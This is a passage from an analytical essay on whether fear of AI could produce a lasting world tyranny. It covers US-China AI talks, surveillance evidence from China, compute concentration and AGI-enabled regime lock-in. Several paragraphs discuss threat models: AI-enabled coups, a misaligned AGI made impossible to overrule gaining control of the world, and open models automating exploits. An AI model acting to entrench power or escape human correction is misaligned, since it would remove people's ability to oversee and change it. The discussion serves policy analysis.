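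Even the incident channel needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might qualify. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September summit's modest results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve given their relations.

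Bessent was somewhat more ambitious in a speech on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This is much broader than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has announced a way to check the new understanding. Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the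 meeting also left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

On the day he met Xi, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, reports that he opposed "robust regulation" instead. Either wording rules out a world regulator. Xi has been more willing to discuss one. At the previous year's summit he called for a global body to govern AI, and Firstpost names the proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. If the United States refused to join, a body proposed by China would have no authority over the companies that build the leading models.

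A few days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. China was not among them. Fear of a rival's technology tends to produce alliances like this one, which cannot become a world state while the rival remains outside.

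| Response to AI in 2026 | Is it binding? | Who holds the control? | Does it cross borders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | No | Each company | Only within the company's own operations |
| American review before release (June) | No | The federal government, if the developer agrees | No |
| EU enforcement powers (August) | Yes | The European Commission | Yes, for companies that offer models in Europe |
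| White House accord (September) | No | The companies, with outside auditors | No, though the companies operate worldwide |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September) | No | Each government separately | Yes, but only to exchange information |
| US-China understanding on military AI (November) | Apparently not | Each government over its own forces | Both governments accept the same principle |

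### What another catastrophe might change

Thiel is right that fear makes people propose world authorities. The United States, then the most powerful country in the world, proposed one in 1946. Fear also strengthens national governments, as the Atomic Energy Act and the Patriot Act show. But his mechanism fails when rival governments would have to give up their own power, because frightened governments usually want to control a dangerous technology themselves. The Soviet Union refused to give up its power in 1946, and the United States and China show no sign of giving up theirs now.

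Eighty years without a world state is weaker evidence against Thiel than it looks. Suppose fear has the same chance h of producing one every year. The chance of eighty years without one is then (1 − h)⁸⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when h is about 3.7 per cent. This gives good reason to reject annual chances much higher than 3.7 per cent, but not slightly lower ones. Yet a chance of 3.7 per cent a year would make a world state almost certain within another century. It is more informative that no major power has agreed in those eighty years to put its own nuclear weapons under international control.

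A follower of Thiel might say that this is the katechon at work, and that Trump's speech in Shenzhen was an example of it. But if both a world authority and resistance to one would confirm the theory, no event could count against it, and nobody could use it to estimate how likely the world state is.

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. Governments closed borders, kept people at home and tracked their contacts, which supports Thiel's belief that frightened people will accept a great deal. But national and local authorities imposed these controls, and they lifted most of them within about three years. Under the treaty that WHO members adopted in May 2025, the organisation may not order lockdowns or vaccinations, and the United States left the organisation in January 2026.

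The results of an AI disaster might depend on whom people blamed. If a terrorist group used AI to cause a pandemic, Washington and Beijing would both have reason to fear every small group with access to a powerful model, and they might quickly agree to control chips and inspect laboratories everywhere else. This is the most plausible way for Thiel's mechanism to work, and it would produce joint rule by two powers before it produced a world state. If a Chinese military system caused the disaster, or Americans merely believed that one had, fear would more likely lead to faster rearmament and perhaps war.

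After a catastrophe, a panicked government would also use the controls it already had. The American review of new models could become compulsory very quickly, under the confidential rules that officials and companies have already worked out. A new international inspectorate would take much longer to set up, as the consultants of 1946 discovered. A catastrophe would therefore probably first strengthen national executives, including the American president, who already receives the most advanced models before the public does.

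## Does AI favour central governments or those who resist them?

A stronger national government is more worrying if AI also helps it to control its own people. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay for the weekly Tribune in October 1945, George Orwell argued that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make tend to be ages of despotism, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He thought the American and French revolutions were possible because craftsmen almost anywhere could make a musket.

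Only three or four countries seemed able to build an atomic bomb, so Orwell expected it to concentrate power further. He predicted two or three super-states that would tacitly agree not to bomb one another and would threaten only people who could not retaliate. Unlike Thiel, he did not expect them to merge. He thought a bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might have returned the world to barbarism, but might also have ended the centralised police state. Bostrom also imagined a bomb that was easy to make, but expected it to lead to much more policing.

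The rule that expensive weapons favour despots did not hold up very well after 1945. Algeria won independence from France in 1962, two years after France tested its first nuclear weapon, and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up. A government cannot use a nuclear bomb to arrest a trade unionist or to hold a province it wants to tax. Expensive weapons help a despot most if he can use them selectively at home, as he could use AI to identify one person in a crowd.

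AI is also hard to classify by Orwell's rule because it has several costs. Training a leading model is very expensive, copying it costs almost nothing, and the cost of running it rises with each copy in use. A published model can therefore spread easily, but few organisations can afford to run a million copies at once. Some uses also depend on information that only a state has. The police can match a protester's face to a national identity database, but a protester with the same software has no such database for identifying plain-clothes officers.

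Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". In Myanmar, rebels used cheap commercial drones to help capture many army posts in 2023. The army then acquired Chinese drones and jamming equipment, and by 2025 it was retaking towns.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best statistical evidence on AI and repression comes from China before language models were widely used. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. In about 28,000 of these contracts, police or other security agencies bought from firms that make facial-recognition software. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

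Police buy more software where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison of cities could make the software appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which can keep protesters at home and which police can't control. They took 18 weather measurements and had an algorithm select the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day.

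Local police responded to unrest by buying more facial recognition in the following three months. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate was higher, at 0.35 to 0.38, when it was based only on unrest driven by weather.

Beraja and colleagues then asked whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets had less effect where the police already owned more of this software. Their main estimate was approximately

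effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × S

where S is the police's stock of facial recognition, in standard deviations above the average. A stock one standard deviation above average therefore reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Software and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by half or more, while cameras alone did not. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect either, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run cities. But the estimate for software alone is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to about a half.

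A year after buying the software, police forces were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is early evidence for the fear that AI will let rulers stop depending on people who can refuse orders. A patrol officer may pretend not to recognise his neighbour at a protest, but using cameras to identify protesters removes that discretion.

Repression in China helped to fund new technology, whereas the tyrant Thiel describes suppresses it. In the two years after winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, firms produced about ten more software products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of 49 per cent. Some of these products were for ordinary businesses, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting.

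Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. Most of the unrest they counted was local and did not threaten the regime. By November 2022, the police had spent nearly a decade buying these systems, but surveillance did not stop one of the largest waves of protest in decades. Crowds in many cities protested against Covid lockdowns, some holding up blank sheets of paper. The police used phone data to track down and punish participants, but the government abandoned most of its lockdown policy within weeks.

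### Censorship, exports and the cost of listening

Most evidence about newer systems comes from leaks and company documents, which reveal more about what governments want than about how well the systems work. In March 2025, TechCrunch described a leaked collection of 133,000 examples for training a language model to flag sensitive Chinese writing, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Nobody has established who built the system. Older censorship software searches for forbidden words, while a language model can also recognise a historical analogy or a joke about an unpopular official.

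*The Party's AI*, a December 2025 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, describes how Chinese technology companies sell AI censorship tools to other businesses and how police, courts and prisons use AI. It also describes efforts to build models that can monitor conversations in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. Censors who could not read these languages used to need human translators, who were scarce and might sympathise with the speakers.

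Governments that cannot build such systems can import them. A 2023 follow-up to *AI-tocracy* found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese facial recognition, particularly in years of unrest. It did not find the same pattern in American exports. In September 2025, more than 100,000 leaked documents from the Chinese company Geedge Networks showed that it had supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar with systems for monitoring and blocking internet traffic. Much of this technology works without advanced AI, but the trade weakens Orwell's rule, because a poor government can now buy a system that only a rich one could develop.

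A rough calculation suggests that the hardware for mass listening would not cost much either. Suppose a billion people each speak and write 20,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) a day, and a government analyses every token with a small model of 10 billion parameters. This takes about 20 billion operations per token, or 4 × 10²³ a day. An H100 chip working at half its capacity performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the government would need about 4,600 chips, which would have cost roughly $145 million in 2025. Many governments could afford that. Collecting the speech would be harder, because it requires either microphones everywhere or control of people's phones.

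### The knowledge problem and the dictator's dilemma

Douthat told Thiel that the totalitarian states of the twentieth century failed partly because their rulers did not know what was going on. One explanation for their ignorance is Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered among many people. He used tin as an example in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). If a tin mine closes, the price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less tin, although hardly any of them know why. A planner without prices would have to find out about the mine and then work out which of thousands of factories could best manage with less.

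The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave the other explanation, the "dictator's dilemma", in the 1990s. The more a dictator frightens his subjects, the less he can believe what they tell him. Suppose a share d of the population opposes him, and fear silences a share f of these opponents. He hears complaints from

d × (1 − f)

of the population. If 10 per cent oppose him and fear silences 70 per cent of them, 3 per cent complain. If 60 per cent oppose him and fear silences 95 per cent of them, 3 per cent still complain. Romania's Communist Party unanimously re-elected Nicolae Ceaușescu as its leader in November 1989. A crowd jeered him in Bucharest a month later, and four days after that soldiers executed him.

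The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that AI could remove both handicaps. Communist planners could not process enough information in one place, but machine learning generally works better with more data, so a government that collects everything might outperform a society whose information is spread among many companies. AI might also make a dictator less dependent on what people tell him. It could infer their opinions from what they buy, whom they meet and which videos they stop watching, all of which are harder to fake than an answer to an official.

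This argument is weaker against Hayek than against Wintrobe. Prices record choices that people make with their own money, so a government that forbids those choices loses the data. A planner's AI also cannot collect knowledge that does not exist yet, such as whether customers would like a shop that nobody has been allowed to open. But a dictator does not have to plan the whole economy. China's rulers leave most prices to markets and still suppress political opposition, so they can avoid much of Hayek's problem.

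AI could ease the dictator's dilemma considerably, at least at first. Once people know that the government studies their purchases and friendships, they will hide their behaviour or fake loyalty there too, perhaps by leaving their phones at home or praising the leader in private messages. But few people could keep this up all day for years, so the dictator would still learn more than Ceaușescu did, though less than the system's vendors promise.

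### How a regime's errors return to it

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI will make dictators more confident without making them better informed. They compare governments to machines that correct themselves by checking results. In a democracy, leaders learn from elections, opposition parties and newspapers when a policy has failed, although each can be misleading. Autocracies have weaker checks, so their leaders often rely on numbers, and officials learn to produce the numbers those leaders want.

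After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting disease. But when a new virus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials punished Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned about it, and kept reporting no new cases until important political meetings had ended. President Xi Jinping credited big data and AI with much of the success of his campaign against rural poverty. He later acknowledged that some officials had met their targets by moving villagers into city apartments, where they became poor again. Better software would not have solved either problem, because the officials controlled the data that went into it.

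AI could also repeat a ruler's prejudices. Suppose two districts contain equally many dissidents, but the police start with 60 per cent of their patrols in the first and so make about 60 per cent of their arrests there. If a program then assigns patrols in proportion to the square of each district's past arrests, to concentrate them on trouble spots, the first district's share rises to about 69 per cent in the next round, then to 83 and 96. Each time, the arrests seem to confirm the program's predictions. In a democracy, people in the first district can go to court or to a newspaper, but in a dictatorship they may be arrested for complaining.

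Searching for rare enemies makes this worse. Suppose one person in 10,000 is plotting against the regime, and a program correctly classifies 99 per cent of plotters and 99 per cent of everyone else. In a country of a billion people, it flags 99,000 plotters and about 10 million innocent people, so about 99 in every 100 suspects have done nothing. A dictator may not mind, but if his police record these suspects as enemies and engineers use the records to train the next version, that version will flag still more innocent people.

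Censorship can also destroy useful information. Farrell and colleagues mention a 2013 study which suggested that China's censors were slow to delete some online complaints because the complaints helped the leadership learn about local problems. Software that deletes complaints within seconds would remove this source of information unless the ruler kept private copies and someone showed them to him.

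*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* presents a theoretical model of how an intelligent dictator can end up misinformed. Repression reduces the immediate threat to him, but it also increases what he stands to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, makes worse decisions and has more reason to repress. AI might break this cycle, because an AI system can be competent and obedient, and it has no career to protect. But the engineers who train it would still be afraid of the ruler, and if he believed that his war was going well, few of them would want to deliver a system whose output contradicted him.

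Farrell and colleagues wrote shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and some of their argument is now dated. They doubted that AI could change people's political beliefs, but their evidence was mostly about advertising and video recommendations, and we can infer little from it about a chatbot that argues with somebody for months. Their point about feedback holds up better because it depends on how people behave under a dictatorship rather than on the limits of the software.

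They overstate how likely bad information is to bring a regime down. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials reported imaginary harvests and the state took grain from starving villages. Tens of millions of people died, but the Communist Party stayed in power. *AI-tocracy* and *Spirals of Delusion* are therefore compatible. AI may help a government to suppress protests while the government makes the mistakes that would provoke them.

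### Who owns the computing power

Surveillance needs only a few thousand chips, but developing the best models and running millions of copies of them needs far more. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google owned the most, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The world total had passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

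The companies that use AI chips often do not own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, 0.6 million. The estimates have wide margins of error, but these five developers used roughly two-fifths of the world's total computing power from AI chips. OpenAI's use had grown about seventeenfold in two years. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from larger companies, which could in principle cut off their access.

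These figures show how few companies a state would need to control, but not that AI already favours the state, since no central government owns the chips. The United States has legal authority over all five of the largest owners, although some of their data centres may be in countries whose governments could seize them. China is in a weaker position. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* treats Chinese hardware as the property of companies, not the government, and excludes smuggled chips.

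### Why a short lag leaves a large advantage

Open-weight models are the best evidence that AI could help people resist a powerful government or company. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Some of them also took much less computing power to train. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January, scored 148 on Epoch's general index, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. Epoch's estimates suggest that Kimi K2.5 took roughly a tenth as much computing power to train as GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

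More recent comparisons are less encouraging for open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports lags of about seven months on a visual test that uses furniture assembly and six to seven months on cyber skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a cyber lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

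| Ability | Date of the estimate | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber skills (AISI) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These tests measure different things, so they do not prove that the lag is growing. *How far behind are open models* argues that the lag is almost twice what public tests show, because open models do worse on private tests. If so, the general lag in May was closer to eight months than four.

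Even if every new model were published immediately, the owner of more chips would have a great advantage. Suppose a government has a million H100s and an opposition group has sixteen. If both run the same model, the government can do 62,500 times as much work. Now suppose that the group's model is four months behind, and that better methods triple every year the work each chip can do. The lag multiplies the government's advantage by only 3^(4/12), or about 1.4, to roughly 90,000.

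Extra computing power is especially useful for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a way into a computer. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent with ten attempts and more than 99 per cent with five hundred. Computing power also helps its owner build the next model. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with the equivalent of a million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025.

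The lag can also help governments and large companies. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. A small human-rights group may have no such access, and the police may use a closed model against it months before it can run anything comparable. The group also depends on companies such as Moonshot continuing to publish their models. A government could order them to stop, although it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

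A large state's advantage is much smaller when a task needs little computing power. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. Dissidents could afford that, and so could criminals or a provincial police force that wanted to read the dissidents' messages. A large state also has many more computers to protect than a small group.

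People who oppose a government often need only to communicate safely, translate a document or check an official claim. A laptop may soon be enough for much of this, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models of a year earlier or less. A model on a laptop would keep working if the government shut down the internet, as Iran's did during protests in November 2019, but its owner would have no easy way to share the results.

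## Could a world regime last, and would it be as bad as extinction?

Thiel compares a world state to "East Germany with no escape" and thinks nobody could reverse it. East Germany lasted 41 years, and Nazi Germany only 12. A world regime that fell as quickly might kill tens of millions of people, but humanity could recover from it, so it would not meet Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. People who fear the regime more than the technology need a reason to expect it to last much longer than those two states did.

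### Why past totalitarian regimes softened

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether those regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. He argues that neither popular resistance nor economic failure brought them down. Hitler had no serious opponents inside Germany once he was dictator, and he fell because he attacked countries that could defeat him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Communist rule was very secure while the two were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

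Caplan blames succession instead, because a founder who believes in the cause cannot make sure that his successors will believe in it too. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. By the 1980s the Soviet leadership was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and in 1985 it appointed the 54-year-old Gorbachev, who lost control of his moderate reforms. In China, Deng Xiaoping began to dismantle Mao's system within a few years of Mao's death. Caplan thinks the Soviet Union could have avoided collapse if its leaders had considered only hardliners for Gorbachev's job.

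These new leaders had lost faith partly because they could see how people lived elsewhere. Some news got past the censors to ordinary citizens, but senior officials were especially likely to see the outside world for themselves. A regime can shut itself off, as Albania and North Korea did, but it then falls behind its neighbours, who may eventually be able to remove it at little risk. A world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no free countries for its officials to envy or keep up with. Caplan adds that its leaders might prefer stagnation, since officials can follow a rule against all change more easily than a rule against dangerous change. This provides a reason, missing from Thiel's own argument, for the regime to keep suppressing technology after the original fear has faded.

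Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make such a regime last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet state kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and party insiders ended the system. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep secret sceptics out of the leadership, drugs that make people docile, and treatments that stop a dictator from ageing. If he is right, the cameras that Chinese police use to identify protesters matter less for a regime's lifespan than AI that could detect a rising official's private beliefs.

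The evidence for this theory is thin, as Caplan acknowledges. There have been few totalitarian regimes, and he counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation. North Korea has managed succession twice by keeping power in one family, and its nuclear weapons make it harder for richer neighbours to remove the regime. The regime may eventually fall, as Caplan's theory predicts, but its survival since 1948 suggests that a totalitarian regime can last for several generations even in a world with many better alternatives.

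### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admitted that the figure involved guesswork. He also said how it would change if he learned more about the future.

| What Caplan supposes | His probability of a lasting totalitarian world government |
|---|---|
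| Nothing beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same technology arrives, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures are one economist's judgements. He did not derive them from a model or a set of past cases, and someone else who knew the same history could reasonably choose numbers several times higher or lower. They do show that he thinks political unification matters much more than who controls genetic screening. The first changes his estimate of the risk 250-fold, and the second changes it about threefold.

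They also have an implication that he does not draw out. If the number of countries could only stay the same or fall to one, an overall risk of 5 per cent would mean that the chance of unification was

(5 − 0.1) / (25 − 0.1) ≈ 0.2

or about 20 per cent. A partial merger into a few large states would complicate the sum, but Caplan evidently thinks a world government is quite possible. He also thinks that a world with only one government would still have three chances in four of avoiding a thousand-year tyranny. That is a good deal more hopeful than Thiel, who treats one-world government and totalitarianism as practically the same outcome.

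While Caplan was writing the chapter, Bostrom objected that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does, and that a country which made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might conquer the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications would stop the first country from keeping a breakthrough to itself for long enough to do this, so any world government would begin democratically, though it might decay later. The short lags between today's leading AI models fit his reply. But *AI-enabled coups* describes how automated research might turn a short lead into a long one, in which case a world regime could be tyrannical from the start.

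### How long autocracies have lasted

Political scientists have much better records of ordinary dictatorships. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), Geddes, Wright and Frantz identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Together these regimes ruled for 4,587 years in that period, or about 16 years each. Their true average lifespan was longer, because some began before 1946 and dozens were still in power in 2010. Because of those survivors, the average chance of collapse was somewhat below 280/4,587, or about 6 per cent, a year.

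Geddes and colleagues define a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who can influence them. A regime can therefore outlive its leader, and one autocracy can replace another. Iran has had two autocratic regimes since 1925, a monarchy and then a government of clerics, with no democracy in between. About 45 per cent of leadership changes also ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that collapsed were replaced by another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

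This matters for Thiel's claim because people who escape one world tyranny only to fall under another are no freer. Geddes and colleagues found that counting only transitions to democracy makes autocratic regimes seem to last about twice as long as they do. Most of the regimes they studied were also authoritarian, not totalitarian, and Caplan thinks authoritarian regimes last longer because comparison with other countries demoralises them less. Given these points, a 2 per cent yearly chance of collapse is a fairly cautious figure for a long period of unfree government, and a regime with that chance would be sturdier than most of those in the data.

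If the yearly chance of collapse is always c, the chance of lasting t years is

(1 − c)ᵗ

and small differences in c have enormous effects over long periods.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting a century | Chance of lasting a millennium |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | Effectively none |
| 2% | 13% | About 1 in 600 million |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.07% | 93% | 50% |

A regime that begins with a 2 per cent annual risk of ending would have to cut that risk by more than 96 per cent to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years. No ruler in the data came close to showing he could do this.

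A world regime lies outside these data because every one of the 280 had neighbours. Foreign armies removed some of them. Others faced sanctions, exiles who organised abroad, or broadcasts that told their citizens what the censors had cut. A world regime would face none of these, but it would also have no foreign patron to rescue it and no external enemy to help keep its elite united. Foreign patrons have saved many dictators, as Soviet tanks saved Hungary's communists in 1956, and Orwell's three superstates in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* need their endless war to supply an enemy. Nobody has tried to govern eight billion people from one capital. The provinces of large empires have often broken away, and a single province that broke free would give everyone else something to compare the regime with.

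Even if having no rivals helped the regime on balance, it would probably not be enough to make it last. Suppose the regime has a 2 per cent risk of falling each year, and outsiders account for half of that risk. Removing them leaves 1 per cent, which gives the regime a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century but only about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting a millennium. To last that long, it would have to deal with the generals, ministers and heirs who would still be there.

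### Dictators who do not age

With life extension, a dictator might not need an heir. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used a database of political leaders to estimate how much ageing contributes to their loss of power. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, that authoritarian leaders who did not age would rule for only about four years longer than the average of about twelve. The gain is small because most dictators lose power to ambitious people around them, who would not age either.

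Caplan had given the same podcast a very different answer, that an immortal Stalin would have an 80 per cent chance of still ruling Russia. To have that chance of ruling until 2018, 65 years after his actual death, Stalin would need a yearly risk of losing power of about 0.3 per cent. A ruler with Sandberg's average of 16 years has a yearly risk of about 6 per cent, and less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting 65 years. That average may overstate Stalin's risk, because he had already held power for decades and murdered most of his plausible rivals. In Sandberg's own model, the danger falls after a ruler's first years, when he has many enemies, and rises again later, partly because of age. Caplan's estimate still seems high, given that Stalin's subordinates had good reason to fear him.

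Averages are also a poor guide to the risk of permanent tyranny, because that risk comes from exceptionally durable regimes. Suppose 98 out of a hundred possible world regimes had a 6 per cent yearly chance of collapse, and the other two had found a method that reduced it to 0.01 per cent. The average regime would look fragile, but one picked at random would have nearly a 2 per cent chance of lasting a millennium, entirely because of those two. Data from 1946 to 2010 cannot rule out such a method if it depends on technology that nobody had then.

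There are slight signs that dictators are staying in power longer. According to Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Better medicine may explain this, or dictators may have become better at keeping power.

### Preserving a regime's goals with AI

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman think AI could supply the missing method. Their 2022 report *AGI and Lock-in* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursued them for millions of years or longer. The result would be lock-in, in which institutions or values become so entrenched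 that later generations cannot change them.

The philosopher William MacAskill restates their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant government writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand it and want to enforce it. It then builds every police and military machine to obey the constitution, to accept the AGI's rulings in disputes, and to stop anyone from making machines that would not obey. As these systems learn, they may drift from their original purpose. The government can check them by restarting an exact copy of the first AGI and asking whether it approves of them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution in place of the Supreme Court.

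This would solve the problem that Caplan thinks ended totalitarianism, because the regime would never need to find a loyal successor. The digital record would be very hard to lose. If the government keeps ten copies in different places, each with a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in any year, and replaces lost copies annually, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. That assumes the losses are independent, but a software flaw or a saboteur with access to every site could destroy all the copies at once.

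MacAskill describes other ways to reach the same result. A dictator could copy his own mind, or train an AI to imitate it closely, and give the copies every seat in the cabinet and every command in the army. He could also design a population that wanted to obey him. MacAskill points out that such a dictatorship need not be totalitarian, since a ruler who knows that his subjects will never rebel has no need to watch them. Neither Linz's distinction between authoritarian and totalitarian regimes nor Thiel's list of financial controls would then help much in recognising the danger.

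A government would not need all this technology on its first day. MacAskill suggests that rulers who are secure for ten years could use the time to make themselves secure for twenty, then forty, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If a regime's risk of failing stays constant at 10 per cent per decade, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 38,000. If the risk is instead 10 per cent per stage, and each stage is twice as long as the last, the regime has a nearly even chance of getting through seven stages, or 1,270 years. If the risk also halves at each stage, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

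### Objections to permanent lock-in

The argument assumes that somebody can give an AGI exactly the goals they intend. Scher and colleagues want to halt AI development because nobody can do this now. A ruler who gets the goals slightly wrong and then makes the AGI impossible to overrule would give it control of the world, which is a different catastrophe from a lasting human regime. This is a strong reason to doubt that lock-in is close, but it does not show that lock-in is impossible, because a regime could learn to give an AGI the goals it intends even if nobody else benefited.

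A constitution also has to cover situations that its writers never imagined. The original AGI, restarted after five hundred years, would have no information about the world it had to judge. The government could teach it, but it might then reach new conclusions from what it learned, as the systems it was supposed to check had done. Whoever taught it would also have considerable influence over its rulings. Goals as simple as "keep this family in power" would survive this process better than a complicated ideology, so the regime most likely to last may be one with few ideological commitments.

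MacAskill disputes the common view that the effects of anything we do today will fade over long periods, as they nearly always have. He argues that past change does not guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. In the past, rulers died, misjudged what was coming and lost wars to foreigners, and new inventions upset every settled order. He thinks technology could remove most of these causes of change, and that disruptive inventions may run out. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that lock-in cannot happen. He also estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty in the value of the long-run future, but this is another personal judgement, and it depends on AGI arriving soon and making progress explosive.

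He also concedes that a dictator could change his mind or give up power. Such a regime would last only as long as its rulers chose to continue it.

The most important objection to Thiel's argument follows from his own description of the regime he fears most. It comes to power by promising a frightened public that it will ban AI, but AI is also the best tool for making the regime permanent. If it keeps the promise, it has to rely on human officials, who grow old, quarrel and lose faith, and its chance of lasting a millennium would probably be tiny even without foreign rivals. If it breaks the promise and builds AGI for its own use, it might last, but it would then hold power in the same way as a regime that arrived by the seizure route.

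Keeping several governments would not necessarily prevent lock-in either. MacAskill notes that if defending territory became much easier than conquering it, each state could entrench its own system within its borders. Two countries could also sign a treaty that AGI would enforce for as long as they specified. Some such treaties might be excellent, but anyone who negotiates a halt to AI development should insist that people can still amend the agreement.

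### Whether scholars neglected the danger

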